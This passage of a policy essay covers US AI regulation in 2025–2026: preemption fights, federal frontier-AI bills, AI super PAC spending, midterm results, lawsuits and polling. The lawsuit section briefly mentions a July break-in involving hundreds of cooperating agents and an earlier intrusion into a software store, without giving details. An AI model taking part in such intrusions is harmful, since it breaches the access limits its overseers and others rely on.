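As states began to write these laws, parts of the industry asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal safety rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the clause, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also cites a Forbes estimate that put the lobbying fight at $150 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the main groups defending state laws, drew funding from donors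 concerned with AI safety and expected states to act faster than Congress.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. The order could pressure states but could not overturn their laws, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

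Companies disagree about what should replace the state laws. Andreessen and the other backers of Leading the Future, a political network, want light national rules that override the states. OpenAI has long preferred federal rules to state ones, while Amodei wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. For example, California requires incident reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. If Congress adopted California's deadline as a minimum standard, New York could keep its stricter rule, but it would lose that rule if states were barred from exceeding the federal standard.

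The industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws has some merit, but less than its lobbyists suggest. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 when lives are in danger, meets the deadlines in both California and New York, so laws that differ only in strictness add little work. Laws that define an incident differently or require different tests add much more, and fifty sets of definitions and tests would be a real burden, even for Google. New York avoided much of this problem without action by Congress by copying most of California's law.

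### The federal bills of 2026

By 2026 supporters of preemption were offering federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. In June the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Illinois legislature had just passed its own frontier safety bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the federal testing centre now established only by administrative decision.

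A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but did not want Congress to pass it as written. It recommended a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Weighing preemption against federal powers seems the right way to judge the draft, because three years is a long time in AI and a state that gives up its own law needs something at least as strong in return.

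On 23 July Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement would go further than SB 53. The bill would also set uniform national standards, so the argument about preemption applied to it too. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

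The strongest proposal came from the Senate, where Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised its terms, which Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

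This went further than Gates's plan, which would not make companies wait for approval. A Republican committee chairman was discussing a power over releases that Newsom, a Democrat, had refused to give California two years earlier. The July attack had changed what was politically possible. On 15 September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

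Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the Cruz–Klobuchar talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Trump signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies, on the same day. The talks had already stalled by then, but the agreement gave anyone who disliked the Senate bill a reason to wait.

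Congress has moved faster on narrower harms. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Deepfakes have identifiable victims, and senators could support the bill without agreeing on when superintelligence might arrive.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists another $25 million from OpenAI's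 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Stan (2026) wrote in July, in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, that such committees aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

Brockman's position is hard to follow. In November he and Altman called for a cap on superintelligence and for proof of safeguards at every threshold. Yet the network he helped fund had spent millions against Bores, whose RAISE Act requires much less. Brockman may object only to state regulation, but voters in that race could hardly have guessed that one of the network's main donors wanted stricter limits than Bores had written.

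Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to an affiliated nonprofit at $40 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network, and that Anthropic stipulated its money could not be used on elections. The condition limits the company's direct role, but if Anthropic pays for a group's research and lobbying, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

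Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry. According to Gage, their support comes from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Meta concentrated on the states instead. It started its own committees in 2025, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on state races, beginning in Texas and Illinois. That money is not included in counts of spending on congressional races.

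The totals differ even for Congress. A tracker run by the writer Molly White recorded $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats, while the one Gage used recorded $72.3 million. Of that $72.3 million, committees that want more regulation spent $44.4 million and those that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, contrary to the usual picture of a rich industry facing a few poor campaigners.

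The record may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The race against Alex Bores

By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, for and against Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, Stan reported, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. These two figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million, probably because the trackers count differently. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

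Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, who wrote a state AI law, and that might frighten other legislators. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry had spent more than $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny.

The network was more cautious afterwards. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

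### What the midterm results show

Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

| Network | Policy aim | Results in the general election |
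|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All their targets lost |

The winners Public First backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal bills. The group called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the results do not support a claim that strong. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the defeated candidates were Republicans who might have lost without any AI money in the race.

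A candidate's party predicts the results much better than a donor's view of AI. Public First's record is the best test of this because the network supported candidates of both parties on the same issue. Of the candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, who lost, while Leading the Future, which wanted lighter rules, supported the Democrat, who won.

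Gage reports that the two groups that attacked candidates were "11 for 11", but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so ten people lost. Nine were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing does not explain his defeat, but one race is too few to show that the groups caused it.

Election results also can't measure how campaign spending influences the people who won. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing members' votes or the bills they sponsored before and after such a campaign. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and says it will be active in 2028, so legislators still face the threat of similar spending.

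Local votes on data centres give a clearer sign of public opinion. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, which shows that they will oppose AI companies when given a direct choice. But those measures concerned construction, where people worry about electricity bills and water, so the results do not show what voters think of embedded evaluators.

### What the new Congress will face

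Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills the old Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

In a letter to Democratic leaders on 19 November about who should lead the Senate, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for an AI plan to be ready on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and possibly a special Senate committee on AI. He also asked colleagues to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", a term few senators would have known three years earlier. The letter reflected warnings from AI researchers and executives.

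Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes proposals from other members of Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety. Gates's seven steps and Amodei's principles will compete for the same members' attention.

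Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. Any frontier AI law will therefore probably need the president's consent, and he has wanted preemption since 2025. The most likely bargain is the one Obernolte and Cruz were already discussing, federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. Amodei and others who want states to be free to go further may have to decide how much of that freedom to give up.

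Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that Congress will restrain the industry. He complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws, and said Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". There is some support for his view in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which both became weaker after companies objected. But AI companies and their leaders now finance opposing sides, so one side may reward a legislator who offends the other. Massie's criticism applies better to the range of proposals before Congress, many of which executives wrote or endorsed.

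### Calls for an emergency and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants to go well beyond those proposals. In early December he urged the country to treat AI as a national emergency, and he has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In support, he says company leaders admit they do not fully understand what they are building, though most of them oppose such a measure. Amodei replied that he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought this unlikely.

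On 2 December Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, Fried reported. Her union has members in most congressional districts and helps finance Guardrails Alliance, which gives it political weight that the scientists behind earlier appeals lacked. It also has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, which AI might threaten. The union can be sincere and still have this interest, but if jobs are its concern, it might settle for something like Gates's proposal to reserve teaching for people, which would do nothing about catastrophic risk.

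### The lawsuits

While Congress waited, California took the dispute to court, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case will test the argument, which Sacks favours, that existing liability law can discipline AI companies. OpenAI can reply that no one had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in this way, but the state can point to the earlier intrusion into the same software store, after which OpenAI restarted its experiments within a day.

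On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

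This second case looks much weaker. Under those laws, private plaintiffs normally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. A judge would also have to decide how dangerous AI is and when development could resume, without a statutory standard. Even if the suit fails, chief executives may stop giving warnings if their lawyers expect them to appear in a complaint. The public would then lose one of its few sources of information about models it cannot examine.

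### What the public wants

Polls show that large majorities favour regulation. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

The 91 percent figure is impressive but gives lawmakers little guidance on what to pass. "Guardrails" could mean Gates's incident reports, Amodei's waiting period or a ban on chatbots for children, and respondents can support the word without accepting any tradeoff. Agreement shrinks as the question becomes more specific. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, for example, fewer people supported holding back superintelligence than supported robust regulation. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a particular delay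 if it also meant waiting longer for new medicines, or whether they would still want the rule if China did not adopt it.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, the result does not distinguish voters who fear losing control of AI from those who are angry about their electricity bills. A legislator could satisfy the second group by limiting data centres without regulating frontier models.
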